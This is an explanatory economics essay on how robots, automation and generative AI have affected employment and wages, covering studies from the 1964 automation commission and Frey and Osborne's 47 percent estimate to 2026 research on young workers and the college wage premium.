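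Each new robot was associated with a loss of 5.6 jobs in the area where it arrived, according to *Robots and Jobs in the US Labor Market* (2017), NBER's summary of the first version of Acemoglu and Restrepo's paper. As with Chinese imports, adding up these local losses would exaggerate the national loss, because other areas gain from cheaper goods. Acemoglu and Restrepo adjusted for this with a model of trade between areas, but cautioned that the net effect is hard to measure.

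MIT Sloan puts the national loss at about 400,000 jobs, well under 1 percent of American employment. The United States added roughly one robot per thousand workers between 1993 and 2007, which by these estimates lowered average wages by less than half a percent. Robots therefore can't explain much of the fall in less-educated men's pay. If automation accounts for half or more of the changes in wages between groups, most of the effect must have come from software and other machinery, which are harder to count.

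In Germany, Wolfgang Dauth and three colleagues found that robots also eliminated manufacturing jobs, but that new service jobs fully made up for the loss. Most existing factory workers stayed with their employers and took on new tasks, while the burden fell on young people, who found fewer openings in manufacturing. Germany had several times as many robots per worker as the United States, so a lack of robots does not explain the milder result. Strong worker representation and large export industries may have helped, but we cannot tell which of these mattered by comparing only two countries.

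Georg Graetz and Guy Michaels compared industries in 17 rich countries from 1993 to 2007. They found that robots raised productivity and did not significantly reduce total employment, although the share of work done by low-skilled people fell. These results support the idea that robots displace particular workers.

### Companies that buy robots hire more people

Studies of individual companies seem to contradict the local studies. Michael Koch and colleagues found that Spanish manufacturers that adopted robots increased employment by about 10 percent, while the others lost jobs.

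Restrepo replies that the model predicts this growth, and that we can't infer the total effect on employment from it. Suppose two companies each make 1,000 chairs a year with 100 workers. One buys robots, so each of its workers can now make 15 chairs instead of 10. It cuts its prices, sells 1,800 chairs and employs 120 people. Its competitor's sales fall to 400 chairs, so it needs only 40 workers. The company with robots has hired 20 more people, but total employment has fallen from 200 to 160.

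Acemoglu, Claire Lelarge and Restrepo found this pattern in France. Only 598 of about 55,000 manufacturers in their data bought robots between 2010 and 2015, but those companies accounted for a fifth of manufacturing employment. These companies hired more people, their competitors shrank, and total employment in the affected industries fell. Philippe Aghion and colleagues used a broader measure of automation in French manufacturing and found that employment rose even across whole industries, especially those facing foreign competition. A French company that automates may take customers from companies abroad, and jobs lost there would not appear in French data.

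James Bessen and colleagues followed workers in the Netherlands whose employers had made a large investment in automation. Over the next five years, these workers lost a total of about 9 percent of a year's earnings, mainly because some of them left and spent time without work. So a company can automate and grow while some of the people who worked there become worse off.

Economists now mostly accept that after automating, companies pay a smaller share of their income to workers and employ relatively fewer people in the jobs that machines can do. Restrepo finds wide support for these predictions, though he calls it qualitative and wants better measures of automation. Economists disagree far more about the effect on wages.

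### What the combined studies show

In 2025 Anne Jurkat, Rainer Klump and Florian Schneider published a meta-analysis that combined 2,143 estimates of robots' effect on wages, drawn from 53 papers. They found signs of publication bias, which arises when researchers or journals favor some results over others. Without this bias, imprecise estimates should scatter evenly on both sides of the precise ones. If those on one side are missing, people probably chose not to publish them. The published estimates leaned toward wage losses, but after the researchers corrected for the bias, the average effect was close to zero.

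In another meta-analysis, Dario Guarascio and colleagues combined 33 studies. They found the same bias in research on wages and concluded that robots' average effects on wages and employment were negligible.

This is strong evidence against the idea that robots have greatly reduced wages in general, but weaker evidence against the displacement model, in which some workers lose while others gain. An average effect can be zero because robots did not affect wages or because gains at companies with robots cancel losses at their competitors. Pooling studies of companies, industries and whole countries also mixes estimates that measure different things. But Jurkat and her colleagues checked whether robots favored skilled workers and found only a small effect that was not very robust, which is harder to reconcile with the model than a zero average is.

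### Where new work comes from

Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated in 2019 that displacement reduced demand for American labor by 0.48 percent a year between 1947 and 1987, while reinstatement raised it by 0.47 percent. Between 1987 and 2017, displacement sped up to 0.70 percent a year and reinstatement slowed to 0.35 percent. By this account, faster automation was responsible for nearly two-thirds of the change after 1987, and the slower arrival of new tasks for the rest. But both estimates come from unexplained changes in labor's share of income, so an industry that gained as many tasks as it lost in the same period would appear not to have changed.

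In 2011 Jeffrey Lin looked for new work directly, by comparing successive versions of the official American list of occupations to find job titles that had been added. He found that new work in the 1990s appeared mostly in cities that already had many graduates and a wide variety of industries. Displaced workers in a small factory town may therefore find that the new tasks are far away and require a degree.

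David Autor, Caroline Chin, Anna Salomons and Bryan Seegmiller extended this approach to 1940 through 2018. The Census Bureau keeps an index of job titles that people write on its forms and adds new ones as they become common. "Fingernail technician" entered the index in 2000 and "solar photovoltaic electrician" in 2018. The four economists estimated that about 60 percent of workers in 2018 had job titles that did not exist in 1940.

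They also used the text of patents to separate two kinds of inventions. Some resemble the tasks in an occupation and might replace its workers, while others relate to what the occupation produces and might make its workers more useful. New job titles appeared faster in occupations with more inventions of the second kind. Those occupations also grew, while occupations exposed to automation shrank. After 1980, automation did more to reduce the demand for labor, but the benefit from the second kind of invention did not increase. This evidence broadly supports Acemoglu and Restrepo's account and does not depend on labor's share of income.

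Before 1980, much new work was in middle-paid factory and office jobs. Since then, most has been in well-paid professional jobs, and some in low-paid services. This shift fits the finding that reinstatement began to favor graduates after about 1987, and it may help explain why fewer good jobs were open to people without degrees.

The 60 percent figure is consistent with gradual change. If old titles lost employment at a steady rate, they lost only about 1.2 percent of their remaining share each year, slowly enough for much of the change to happen as older workers retired and younger ones chose different careers. Some new titles also describe familiar work in more detail, while the work under an old title can change a great deal, as secretaries' work did between the 1970s and 2000. The figure does not show whether the people who lost old jobs got the new ones, or what they earned.

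The economy has produced many new jobs since 1940, but that doesn't show that new work will keep appearing fast enough, because the rate depended on which inventions appeared and what customers wanted. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, a new task raises the demand for labor only if people can do it more cheaply than machines. For decades they could, because a new task usually needed a person until somebody built a machine for it. If machines could learn new tasks as quickly as people do, the economy could keep creating new tasks without creating many new jobs.

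## Forecasts of mass job loss and the reassurance of the bank teller

Public debate about technology has focused more on whether people will have jobs than on what they will earn. Several times since the 1950s, writers have warned that machines would soon put millions of people out of work. Economists have usually replied that new jobs would appear, as they had before. That reply is also a forecast, so it needs the same checking as the warnings.

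### The automation commission of 1964

American unemployment rose from 5.0 percent in June 1959 to 7.1 percent in May 1961. Conversable Economist (2014) quotes a 1961 Time article in which many labor experts blamed automation. The worry outlasted the recession. Wessel (2015), in *A century of the Monthly Labor Review*, recalls that in 1964 prominent academics warned of mass unemployment because machines could soon produce almost unlimited output with "little cooperation from human beings."

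That August, Congress created the National Commission on Technology, Automation and Economic Progress and asked it to look ten years ahead. The New York Review of Books noted that only two of the commission's fourteen members were economists. The others included the union leader Walter Reuther and the head of IBM, Thomas Watson, who dissociated himself from any recommendation involving computers because his company sold them.

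*Technology and the American Economy* (1966), the commission's report, concluded that "technology eliminates jobs, not work." It argued that technology helped determine which workers lost their jobs, but that total demand for goods and services mostly determined how many people were unemployed. If output per hour grows by 3 percent a year, the labor force grows by 1.5 percent, and average working hours fall by 0.5 percent, output has to grow by 4 percent a year to keep unemployment steady. American output grew by only 2.4 percent a year between 1953 and 1960, and unemployment rose. After 1960 output grew by slightly more than 4.5 percent a year, and unemployment fell to 4.1 percent by the end of 1965.

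The commission's recommendations were more radical than this conclusion might suggest. It wanted the government to be the employer of last resort, and listed 5.3 million jobs the government could create in places such as hospitals and schools. It also proposed a guaranteed minimum family income and fourteen years of free public education. Even so, Reuther and four other members complained that the report lacked urgency.

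The reassurance about jobs held up well. Unemployment fell to 3.5 percent in the late 1960s. The Bureau of Labor Statistics had projected for the commission that employment would grow by 18.3 million between 1964 and 1975. It grew by about 16.5 million, from 69.3 to 85.8 million. The projection assumed 3 percent unemployment, but the rate in 1975, a recession year, was 8.5 percent.

We can learn little about wages from this success, because Congress had asked the commission mainly about unemployment. The long fall in the pay of men without degrees began a few years after the decade it had studied.

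### Forty-seven percent of American jobs

The best-known warning of the 2010s came from two Oxford researchers, the economist Carl Benedikt Frey and the machine learning specialist Michael Osborne, who estimated in 2013 that 47 percent of American employment was at high risk of computerization.

They first identified three kinds of work that machines still did badly: perceiving and handling objects, creative work, and dealing with people. To measure how much of each an occupation required, they used nine ratings, including finger dexterity, originality and persuasion, from O*NET, a government database.

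They and a group of machine learning researchers then labeled 70 occupations by hand. An occupation got a 1 if they thought the best existing equipment could do all of its tasks, given enough data, and a 0 otherwise. They chose only occupations they felt confident about. Cashiers, dishwashers and paralegals got a 1, while doctors and waiters got a 0.

A statistical classifier extended these judgments to 702 occupations. It gives each occupation a score, f, based on the nine ratings, so that occupations with similar ratings get similar scores. It then converts the score into a probability:

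P = 1 / (1 + e^(−f))

A score of 0 gives a probability of 50 percent, a score of 2 gives 88 percent, and a score of −2 gives 12 percent. Frey and Osborne counted an occupation as high-risk if its probability was above 70 percent. Those occupations accounted for 47 percent of American jobs in 2010.

To test the classifier, the researchers trained it on half of the labeled occupations and compared its predictions with the labels of the other half, repeating this with 100 random splits. Given one occupation labeled 1 and another labeled 0, it ranked them correctly about 89 percent of the time. This shows that the labels were consistent, but they could still have been consistently wrong. If the researchers were too optimistic about robots in kitchens, the classifier would learn that mistake and apply it to similar jobs. It also produced some probabilities that contradicted the labels, such as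 94 percent for waiters, whom the researchers had labeled as safe.

Frey and Osborne wrote that high-risk jobs were potentially automatable over "some unspecified number of years, perhaps a decade or two," and that they did not try to estimate how many jobs machines would actually take. They left out wages, the cost of machines, regulation and the creation of new jobs. But some of their wording encouraged people to read the figure as a forecast. They called the probabilities a rough timeline, and wrote that computers were likely to replace most transportation workers and most office support staff in a first wave.

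The low-risk end of Frey and Osborne's ranking has held up poorly. They thought creative and social work was unlikely to be automated in the next decade or two, and that computers would therefore mainly replace low-paid workers. AI can now prove new theorems. Frey and Osborne gave restaurant cooks a 96 percent probability of automation, but robots still lack the dexterity for much of the work in a restaurant kitchen.

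### The 9 percent reply

In 2016 Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn published a much lower estimate through the OECD. They found that 9 percent of jobs were at high risk, both in the United States and on average across 21 countries.

They shared Frey and Osborne's view of what machines could do, starting from the same probabilities and using the same 70 percent threshold. But Frey and Osborne had given everyone in an occupation the same probability, while they estimated the risk for individual workers, using a survey that asked people what they did on the job. Bookkeeping and accounting clerks, for example, had all been given 98 percent, but only about a quarter of them reported working with neither teamwork nor face-to-face contact. Because tasks like these seemed hard to automate, most people in supposedly high-risk occupations fell below the threshold.

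This is a good reason to distrust the 47 percent figure, but the 9 percent is not a forecast of job losses either. Suppose ten clerks each spend 60 percent of their time on work that software can do. None of their jobs can be fully automated, but four clerks could do the remaining work. The employer might lay off six people, or keep all ten if cheaper service attracts enough new customers.

### What happened to the jobs at risk

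In 2022 Michael Handel of the Bureau of Labor Statistics looked at 27 occupations that well-known writing on automation had cited as examples of vulnerable jobs. Employment in them grew by 7.5 percent between 2008 and 2018, compared with 6.6 percent for all jobs. The table compares his figures for some of these occupations with Frey and Osborne's probabilities.

| Occupation | Probability of computerization | Change in jobs, 2008–18 |
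|---|---|---|
| Telemarketers | 99 percent | −50.9 percent |
| Tax preparers | 99 percent | −9.7 percent |
| Loan officers | 98 percent | −3.5 percent |
| Cashiers | 97 percent | +2.8 percent |
| Paralegals and legal assistants | 94 percent | +13.7 percent |
| Fast-food and counter workers | 92 percent | +29.7 percent |
| Heavy truck drivers | 79 percent | +8.9 percent |

Frey and Osborne gave telemarketing the highest probability of automation of all 702 occupations, and it lost half its jobs. But the bureau's researchers attribute most of that loss to do-not-call lists and caller ID, so the loss is weak evidence that Frey and Osborne were right about automation. Growing demand can also outweigh automation. Online shopping is probably why the number of people who move freight and stock by hand grew by 27.5 percent even as warehouses bought robots.

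Handel treats the 47 percent as a forecast that the number of jobs would fall by 47 percent in twenty years, which Frey and Osborne had not claimed. He is right that such a fall would have been extraordinary. Employment would have to shrink by about 27 percent a decade, and the occupations that shrank by at least 25 percent a decade between 1999 and 2018 had only 9 percent of all jobs in 1999. But his employment figures for these occupations stop in 2018 or 2019, too early to show what would happen over "a decade or two."

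His article also lets us check the bureau's own, calmer forecasts. The bureau had projected that employment in the 27 occupations would grow by 7.8 percent between 2008 and 2018, which was almost exactly right. But this was partly because large errors canceled out, so the total was little help to someone choosing an occupation. Telemarketing lost 51 percent of its jobs, when the bureau had projected a loss of 11 percent, and computer programming lost 41 percent, when it had projected 3 percent.

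### How fast the mix of jobs has changed

Deming, Ong and Summers put these changes in a longer perspective with a measure they call churn. It adds up the size of the change in each occupation's share of employment over a period, whether the share rose or fell.

By Handel's figures, telemarketers held 341,600 of 150.9 million American jobs in 2008, or 0.226 percent, and 167,700 of 161.0 million in 2018, or 0.104 percent. That fall in share adds 0.122 percentage points to churn for the decade, so even halving an occupation this small hardly affects the total. Farming fell from more than 40 percent of jobs in 1880 to less than 2 percent today, an average of more than 2.6 points a decade.

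By this measure, 1990 to 2017 was the most stable period since 1880, even though personal computers and the internet were spreading through the economy. This is strong evidence against the idea that computers were transforming the mix of jobs unusually fast. But churn does not include changes in pay or in the work people do under the same job title. The earnings gap between the top and the middle kept growing throughout this period. The three economists also see signs of faster change since then, including the end of job polarization.

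In *To predict the future of work with AI, study the past*, a post for the newsletter Forked Lightning, Deming calls the 47 percent estimate a spectacular failure and points out that the United States had 22 million more jobs eleven years later. But Frey and Osborne had not tried to predict total employment, so that increase doesn't show whether their estimate was wrong. Deming also argues that new technology spreads slowly. Edison opened his first commercial power plant in 1882, but electricity did not drive half of factory machinery until the early 1920s. If AI spreads as slowly, eleven years is too short to judge what it will do to jobs.

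### The bank teller

Economists who doubt forecasts of mass job loss often cite bank tellers. The number of cash machines in the United States grew from about 100,000 in 1995 to 400,000 in 2010. But Conversable Economist's *ATMs and a Rising Number of Bank Tellers* (2015) reports data from the economist James Bessen showing that the number of tellers held steady and even rose slightly.

Bessen argued that cash machines made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them. Between 1988 and 2004, the average urban branch went from 20 tellers to 13, while the number of urban branches grew by 43 percent. At those rates, 100 branches with 2,000 tellers would become 143 branches with 1,859 tellers, a loss of only 7 percent. The remaining tellers also spent more time advising customers and selling them other services.

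The story shows that automating a task need not reduce employment in the occupation. It is weaker evidence that cash machines saved tellers' jobs, because states and Congress were also loosening the rules on where banks could open branches. Banks might have opened many of the new branches even without the machines.

By the time Bessen's article appeared in 2015, the trend had reversed. According to the Richmond Fed (2025), the number of branches peaked at more than 90,000 around 2010 and has since fallen by roughly 20,000. Burning Glass Institute's *The Case of the Vanishing Teller* reports that teller employment has fallen by nearly 30 percent since 2010, and attributes the decline to digital banking, mobile apps and automation.

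Figures from the Bureau of Labor Statistics imply an even steeper fall. PaymentsJournal's *Why Bank Tellers Won't Become Extinct Any Time Soon* cites the bureau's projection that the number of tellers would drop about 8 percent, from 520,000 in 2014 to 480,000 in 2024. eSkill's *Bank teller hiring in 2026* (2026) quotes the bureau's count for 2025 as 339,200, about 35 percent below the 2014 figure.

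Branch closures account for a little over half of the 181,000 lost teller jobs. *Where's The Bank?* (Adams and Sherlund, 2025) found that the number of branches fell by 19 percent between 2014 and 2024. If the number of tellers per branch had stayed the same, that decline would have eliminated about 99,000 jobs. The rest were lost because the average branch employed fewer tellers.

Cash machines made branches cheaper to run, but phones probably had a different effect because banking apps let customers avoid branches altogether. Bank mergers also led to branch closures, and these figures don't show how many jobs each cause eliminated.

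### Choosing the year to check

A prediction in the 1980s that cash machines would eliminate tellers' jobs would have looked wrong in 2010. By 2025 the jobs were disappearing, but largely for other reasons, so the prediction would still have been wrong about the cause. Someone who correctly noted in 2010 that cash machines had not eliminated the jobs, and predicted that they would therefore remain safe, would have been wrong too. Frey and Osborne gave tellers a 98 percent probability of computerization in 2013. Their estimate now looks more useful as a warning than the bureau's projection, although hundreds of thousands of tellers are still working.

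A forecast of job loss can also seem to come true for other reasons. Chicago Booth Review's *Even Economists Aren’t Sure What AI Will Do to the Job Market* (2026) describes a 1978 BBC program warning that microprocessors would cost millions of jobs. British unemployment passed 3 million a few years later, which seemed to confirm the warning. But economists mostly attribute the rise to a deep recession and tight economic policy, and by the early 2000s unemployment had halved even though microprocessors were widely used.

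Defenders of a forecast without a date can always say that more time is needed. Frey and Osborne's "decade or two", taken literally, runs until 2033. The 1964 commission was more careful and declined to discuss the distant future. Timothy Taylor, who writes Conversable Economist, sometimes cites its report when people worry about mass unemployment today. He is right that many earlier claims that "this time is different" proved wrong, but the commission's forecast covered only the decade to the mid-1970s.

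## Claims about AI and wages since 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and within months economists were estimating how such systems affect jobs and pay. Four of their claims have attracted the most attention. The first three are that AI helps weaker workers catch up with stronger ones, that it is cutting entry-level jobs, and that it is lowering the college wage premium. The fourth, which other economists dispute, is a forecast that AI will have a small effect on the whole economy. All the evidence covers less than four years, and some of it ends before AI could work for hours without help.

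### Do weaker workers gain more?

Two early studies suggested that AI narrows skill gaps. In one, Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond followed about 5,000 customer-support agents while their company gradually introduced an AI assistant that suggested replies. Agents with the assistant solved about 15 percent more problems per hour. New and low-skilled agents gained roughly twice as much as the average, while the best agents gained little. The assistant had learned from past conversations, so it probably passed on what the best agents already did.

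Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang gave 453 college-educated professionals two writing tasks, such as a press release or a short report. Half of them, chosen at random, could use ChatGPT for the second task. They finished it about 40 percent faster than the others, and graders rated their work 18 percent higher. The people who had done worst on the first task improved the most.

In 2024 David Autor used results like these to make a broader argument. He pointed out that expert decisions in medicine, law and software are expensive because few people are qualified to make them. AI could help people with some training but no elite degree make more of these decisions, much as nurse practitioners now do work that only doctors used to do. This could restore some of the middle-paid jobs that computers had eliminated. Autor presented this as something society could achieve, not as a forecast.

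A smaller gap in output between workers does not guarantee a smaller gap in pay. If an AI assistant lets almost anyone do a job well, more people qualify for it and its pay may fall, as happened to inventory clerks. Pay could therefore fall for the new agents in the customer-support study even as the assistant makes them better at the job.

The best evidence on pay comes from Denmark. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 occupations where chatbots are especially useful, including accounting, teaching and software development, and linked their answers to official pay records. Humlum and Vestergaard asked much the same question Krueger had asked about computers, but they could follow the same people over time.

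Suppose chatbot users earned $100,000 before ChatGPT and $106,000 two years later, while non-users went from $90,000 to $95,400. Users now earn 11 percent more, and someone using Krueger's method might have read that gap as a reward for using chatbots. But both groups' pay rose by 6 percent, so the same 11 percent gap existed before ChatGPT. Comparing the two percentage changes, a method economists call difference-in-differences, correctly gives an effect of zero.

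With this method, Humlum and Vestergaard found no effect on earnings or hours by December 2024, even among people who used chatbots daily or said that they saved a lot of time. They could rule out average effects larger than 2 percent. In an earlier version of the study, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), they estimated that the average time saving was 3 percent. Even if employers had raised pay by the full value of that time, it would have risen by only about 3 percent, so the lack of an effect on earnings mostly shows that the gains at work were still small.

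One Danish result gives Autor's argument some support. Chatbot users were more likely than non-users to have moved into a new occupation, often office or IT support, where employers do not require a particular degree. The earnings of users who switched grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed workers. But few users switched, and ambitious people may be more likely both to try a chatbot and to change occupations.

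In other studies, stronger workers gained more. *A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (2025) cites a randomized trial in which Kenyan entrepreneurs whose businesses had been doing well did better with an AI adviser, while those whose businesses had been struggling did worse. A support agent can usually send the suggested reply, but an entrepreneur has to decide which questions to ask and which advice to follow. According to the paper, skilled entrepreneurs may have the tacit knowledge to use AI well.

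AI can also help people without teaching them much. According to SmarterArticles' *AI and the Graduate Premium* (2026), Autor led an experiment in which patent lawyers trained with an AI assistant and later worked without it. Senior lawyers kept their gains, but junior lawyers, on average, did not. A junior lawyer who can do senior work only with the assistant may have little bargaining power, because many other people could do the same.

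In November 2024, Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student at MIT, released a paper that was for a few months the most striking evidence that AI helps stronger workers more. It claimed that an AI tool for discovering materials, used at a company with more than a thousand scientists, had almost doubled the best scientists' output while the bottom third hardly gained. Acemoglu and Autor both praised the paper. In May 2025, MIT announced that it had no confidence in the data or the findings and asked for the paper to be withdrawn. This does not affect the Kenyan trial. But the paper itself provides no evidence, and summaries of this research that still rely on it overstate the case that AI widens gaps between workers.

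The studies of customer support and writing are good evidence that AI narrows gaps in output on well-defined tasks, but nobody has yet shown that it narrows gaps in pay.

### Young workers in exposed occupations

The claim that AI is cutting entry-level jobs rests largely on *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, a study that first appeared in August 2025 and that Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) have since extended to June 2026. They use records from the payroll company ADP, which cover between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers each month. They sort occupations into five equal groups by AI exposure, using GPT-4's ratings of how far language models could speed up each task.

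Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by 11 percent in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and rose by 10 percent in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19 percent lower than it would have been if it had kept pace with the other groups. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

The headline figure has changed several times, partly because the economists changed how they measure the gap.

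| Data up to | Adjusted for events at each company | Simple comparison |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | 13 percent | 15 percent |
| September 2025 | 16 percent | – |
| June 2026 | – | 19 percent |

The adjusted estimate removes anything that affected all workers at a company equally, such as a fall in sales. It was sensitive to how the economists processed the data, so they now emphasize the simple comparison. By that measure, the gap grew by 4 percentage points in eleven months, although a reader of the headlines might assume it grew by 6.

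The gap opened because companies hired fewer young people, not because they laid off more of them. Employment rose by 6 percent across the sample and by 4 percent even in the most exposed occupations, so there is no sign of mass job loss. But the drop in hiring of young people is still a serious problem for someone looking for a first job.

The best evidence that AI is responsible for the fall in young people's employment comes from data on how people use it. The AI company Anthropic publishes estimates of how often its model Claude does a task for the user and how often it works alongside the user. Young people's employment fell most in occupations where Claude mainly did the work itself. In occupations where it mainly assisted, young people's employment held up and older workers' employment grew. An economic slowdown would not obviously produce this pattern.

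### Interest rates and other explanations

Interest rates are the most common alternative explanation. The Federal Reserve began raising them in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared, and companies often stop hiring when borrowing becomes expensive. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that young workers' employment had grown 17.9 percentage points less in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI than in the least exposed fifth. When they controlled for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates, the difference was 17.8 points.

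That test is weaker than it looks because its measure of sensitivity comes from before 2020 and mostly reflects goods-producing industries. It may miss software companies that stopped hiring when investors cut funding. The timing is better evidence, since the gap kept growing after interest rates peaked and started to fall. Excluding computer occupations also left the gap about the same size, and excluding technology companies made it only slightly smaller.

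Controlling for education makes much more difference. When the economists compared occupations with similar shares of college graduates, the 17.9-point gap shrank to 9.1 points and was only marginally significant. If graduates are struggling for another reason, such as schooling they missed during the pandemic, the smaller figure is closer to the truth. But AI may be best at the kind of knowledge colleges teach, in which case controlling for education removes part of the effect the economists are trying to measure.

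The pandemic also complicates the comparison. Exposed occupations did unusually well in 2020, partly because people could do the work from home. The economists estimate that the relative position of young workers in these occupations has fallen by 30 points since its peak in mid-2020, with the first 13 points reversing the earlier boom and the other 17 taking it below its pre-pandemic level. Peter John Lambert and Yannick Schindler used online professional profiles and job advertisements and found that remote work accounted for much of the apparent effect of AI on junior hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues did not find this in the payroll data.

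ADP's customers may also not represent the country. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap in young workers' employment growth between the least and most exposed occupations was 13.2 points in the payroll data but only 2.2 in a large Census Bureau survey, too small to distinguish from zero. In professional, information and financial services, the gaps are similar, at 23.1 points in the payroll data and 21.3 in the survey. The results differ in education, health and public administration, where the survey shows young workers' employment growing much faster in the most exposed occupations than in the least exposed. Some young people who would once have joined an ADP customer may therefore have found similar work elsewhere. The survey's trend is uncertain too, because the Census Bureau changed how it weights the survey in 2024. The 19 percent figure is probably too high for the country, but young people's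 prospects in private white-collar work do seem to have worsened.

Critics also question what exposure means. *We are driving in the fog* (Lichtenberg 2026) reports that Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment company Apollo, compared five measures of exposure. Some are based on what people use AI for, and others on what it could do in theory. The measures differ most for the jobs that people consider most at risk, such as telemarketing and tax preparation. This is a good reason to distrust lists of the most threatened occupations, but it weakens the payroll study less, because that study found similar declines among young workers with five other measures.

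### Did the companies that adopted AI stop hiring?

If AI is cutting entry-level jobs, the cuts should be larger at companies that use it. Humlum and Vestergaard could test this in Denmark because they had asked workers there whether their employers encouraged them to use chatbots. Young people's employment had fallen in occupations exposed to AI in Denmark too, but it had fallen no more at employers that encouraged chatbot use than at others. Humlum and Vestergaard also found no difference in hiring, departures or total pay.

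This is the strongest challenge to the American study. Timing does not fully explain the Danish result. The records stop at the end of 2024, before AI improved a great deal, but the American payroll data already showed a large gap by then.

Comparing employers could still miss some effects of AI. At Danish workplaces that did nothing to promote chatbots, about 40 percent of workers had used one at work anyway, so the two groups of workplaces differed less than they seem to. A company might also stop hiring juniors because it expects to adopt AI next year, or because a competitor that uses AI has taken its customers. The studies of robots in France and Spain had a similar problem.

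Brynjolfsson and colleagues could not identify the employers in their data, so they compared states. Employment of young workers in the most exposed occupations fell by about 19 percent in the states that used Claude most, and the decline was smallest where use was lowest. But states with heavy use also have many technology companies, which may have cut hiring for other reasons.

### Recent graduates in 2026

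American studies from 2026 seem to contradict one another about recent graduates. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found that employment just after college had fallen by 5 percentage points among graduates of the majors most exposed to AI. Their initial earnings had fallen by 13 percent, partly because more of them took jobs in lower-paying industries.

Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked at unemployment in June, July and August 2026, which they expected to be the first summer when enough employers used AI for an effect to show. Unemployment among recent graduates did not jump compared with earlier summers, nor did it rise significantly relative to older graduates or young people without degrees. Counting people who wanted a job but had stopped looking added almost 2 percentage points to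 the rate, but this broader rate did not rise significantly in 2026 either.

Both studies could be right. A graduate who trained as a programmer and now works in a shop is employed but earns less. The Census Bureau paper also focuses on the most exposed majors. If graduates in those majors were a tenth of all graduates, a 5-point fall in their employment rate would lower the rate for all graduates by only half a point, which a household survey could easily miss.

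The Economic Policy Institute was also skeptical that young graduates had suffered much. Its *Class of 2026* reported that the four occupational groups that had added the most jobs since 2023 employed 85 percent of young graduates. But these groups are broad. "Professional and related" work, which grew by 3.1 percent, includes both nurses and programmers, so growth in nursing could hide a decline in programming.

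The workers who lose out may mostly be those without degrees. Dominski and Lee (2025), in *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes*, found that the fall in young people's employment in exposed occupations was concentrated in this group. More than a third of workers in the most exposed quarter of occupations have no bachelor's degree, and many of them do office support work. Unemployment among graduates in exposed occupations still rose by about half a percentage point.

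Employed workers may be finding it harder to change jobs. Ahn and Carollo (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Labor Market Reallocation*, report that since language models appeared, the chances of finding a job or switching to a new one have fallen more for people in occupations with high AI exposure and adoption than for others. The activities they do within the same job have also changed more. Since the pay gains after 2020 went largely to people who changed employers, less switching could hold down wages even where nobody is laid off.

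Young people have had more trouble getting into some occupations exposed to AI. AI is a plausible cause, but no study has yet convincingly separated its effect from those of other changes after 2020.

### The college wage premium since 2022

José Azar, Mireia Giné and Javier Sanz-Espín estimate that the college wage premium, after two decades of little change, fell from 62.6 log points in 2022 to 57.5 in 2026, according to the abstract reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The College Wage Premium in the Generative AI Era* (2026). This means graduates went from earning 87 percent more than other workers to earning 78 percent more.

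The three economists found that wages had grown more slowly since 2022 in occupations more exposed to AI, where graduates are more likely to work. By 2026, pay in a fully exposed occupation was 8.6 log points lower than it would have been with no exposure. They multiplied this by the difference in average exposure between graduates and other workers, and concluded that AI exposure accounts for about 28 percent of the fall in the premium.

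Their figures imply that graduates' average exposure is about 17 percentage points higher than other workers'. Multiplying 0.17 by 8.6 gives about 1.4 log points, or 28 percent of the total fall of 5.1. Even if AI caused all of the slower wage growth in exposed occupations, something else must explain the other 3.7 log points.

The economists say that these results do not establish a cause. For example, office workers, who tend to be in exposed occupations, may have accepted smaller raises in return for working from home. But the calculation could also understate AI's effect. If graduates who cannot get exposed jobs compete for other graduate jobs, pay will fall there too, and comparing occupations will not reveal that fall. A writer at Marginal Revolution called the result interesting but does not think AI is driving the change.

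### Has demand for graduates fallen?

Azar and colleagues also calculate that relative demand for graduates has fallen since 2022, the first sustained fall in a series going back to 1914. This result is more dramatic than the fall in the premium, but less certain, because it depends on the elasticity of substitution.

In the race equation, the change in demand implied by a falling premium depends on σ. The premium fell by about 1.3 log points a year. With Autor, Goldin and Katz's σ of 1.62, supply must have outgrown demand by 1.3 × 1.62, or about 2.1 log points a year. If the relative supply of graduates were still growing by 2.0 log points a year, as it did between 1999 and 2017, demand would have been almost flat. With the same supply growth and the σ of 6.0 that Bengali and colleagues estimated for recent decades, demand would have fallen by almost 6 log points a year.

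The fall also follows a slowdown in demand that began long before ChatGPT. Katz (2025) says in *Beyond the Race between Education and Technology* that this race accounts for most changes in American pay gaps until about 2015, and that inequality has narrowed modestly since. The shortage of low-paid workers after the pandemic had also begun to narrow the gap before 2022.

Hassan, Kalyani and Restrepo (2026), in *The Skill Premium in Times of Rapid Technological Change*, offer an explanation of changes in the college premium that does not rely on AI. They used text data to track the skills that new technologies require, and found that a technology requires fewer skilled workers as it ages. New technologies appeared faster from the 1970s and more slowly from the 2000s. In their model, this pattern raises the college premium by 32 percent and then starts to reverse the increase in the 2010s.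 The model also explains why the premium rose first among young workers, which had puzzled Card and DiNardo.

This account fits the timing of the older slowdown better than AI does, but the economists developed it after the premium had stopped growing. It also fits the years since 2022 awkwardly, because generative AI, if it is like earlier new technologies, should at first have raised the demand for skilled workers. Either AI is different, or the maturing of older technologies has so far outweighed AI's effect.

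*Practice Makes Perfect* (Levy Yeyati, Judzik and Barbiero, 2026) gives some evidence that AI is different. It estimates how much pay rises with each additional year of schooling or experience. According to SmarterArticles, the return to a year of schooling in occupations highly exposed to AI has fallen by 0.55 log points since ChatGPT appeared, about 7 percent of its earlier value. Over four years of college, that adds up to about 2.2 log points.

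Experience became more valuable in about the first 18 years of a career and less valuable after that. This fits the idea that AI supplies what people learn in classrooms more easily than what they learn from practice. The higher value of early experience also makes a first job more important, while first jobs in these occupations are getting harder to find.

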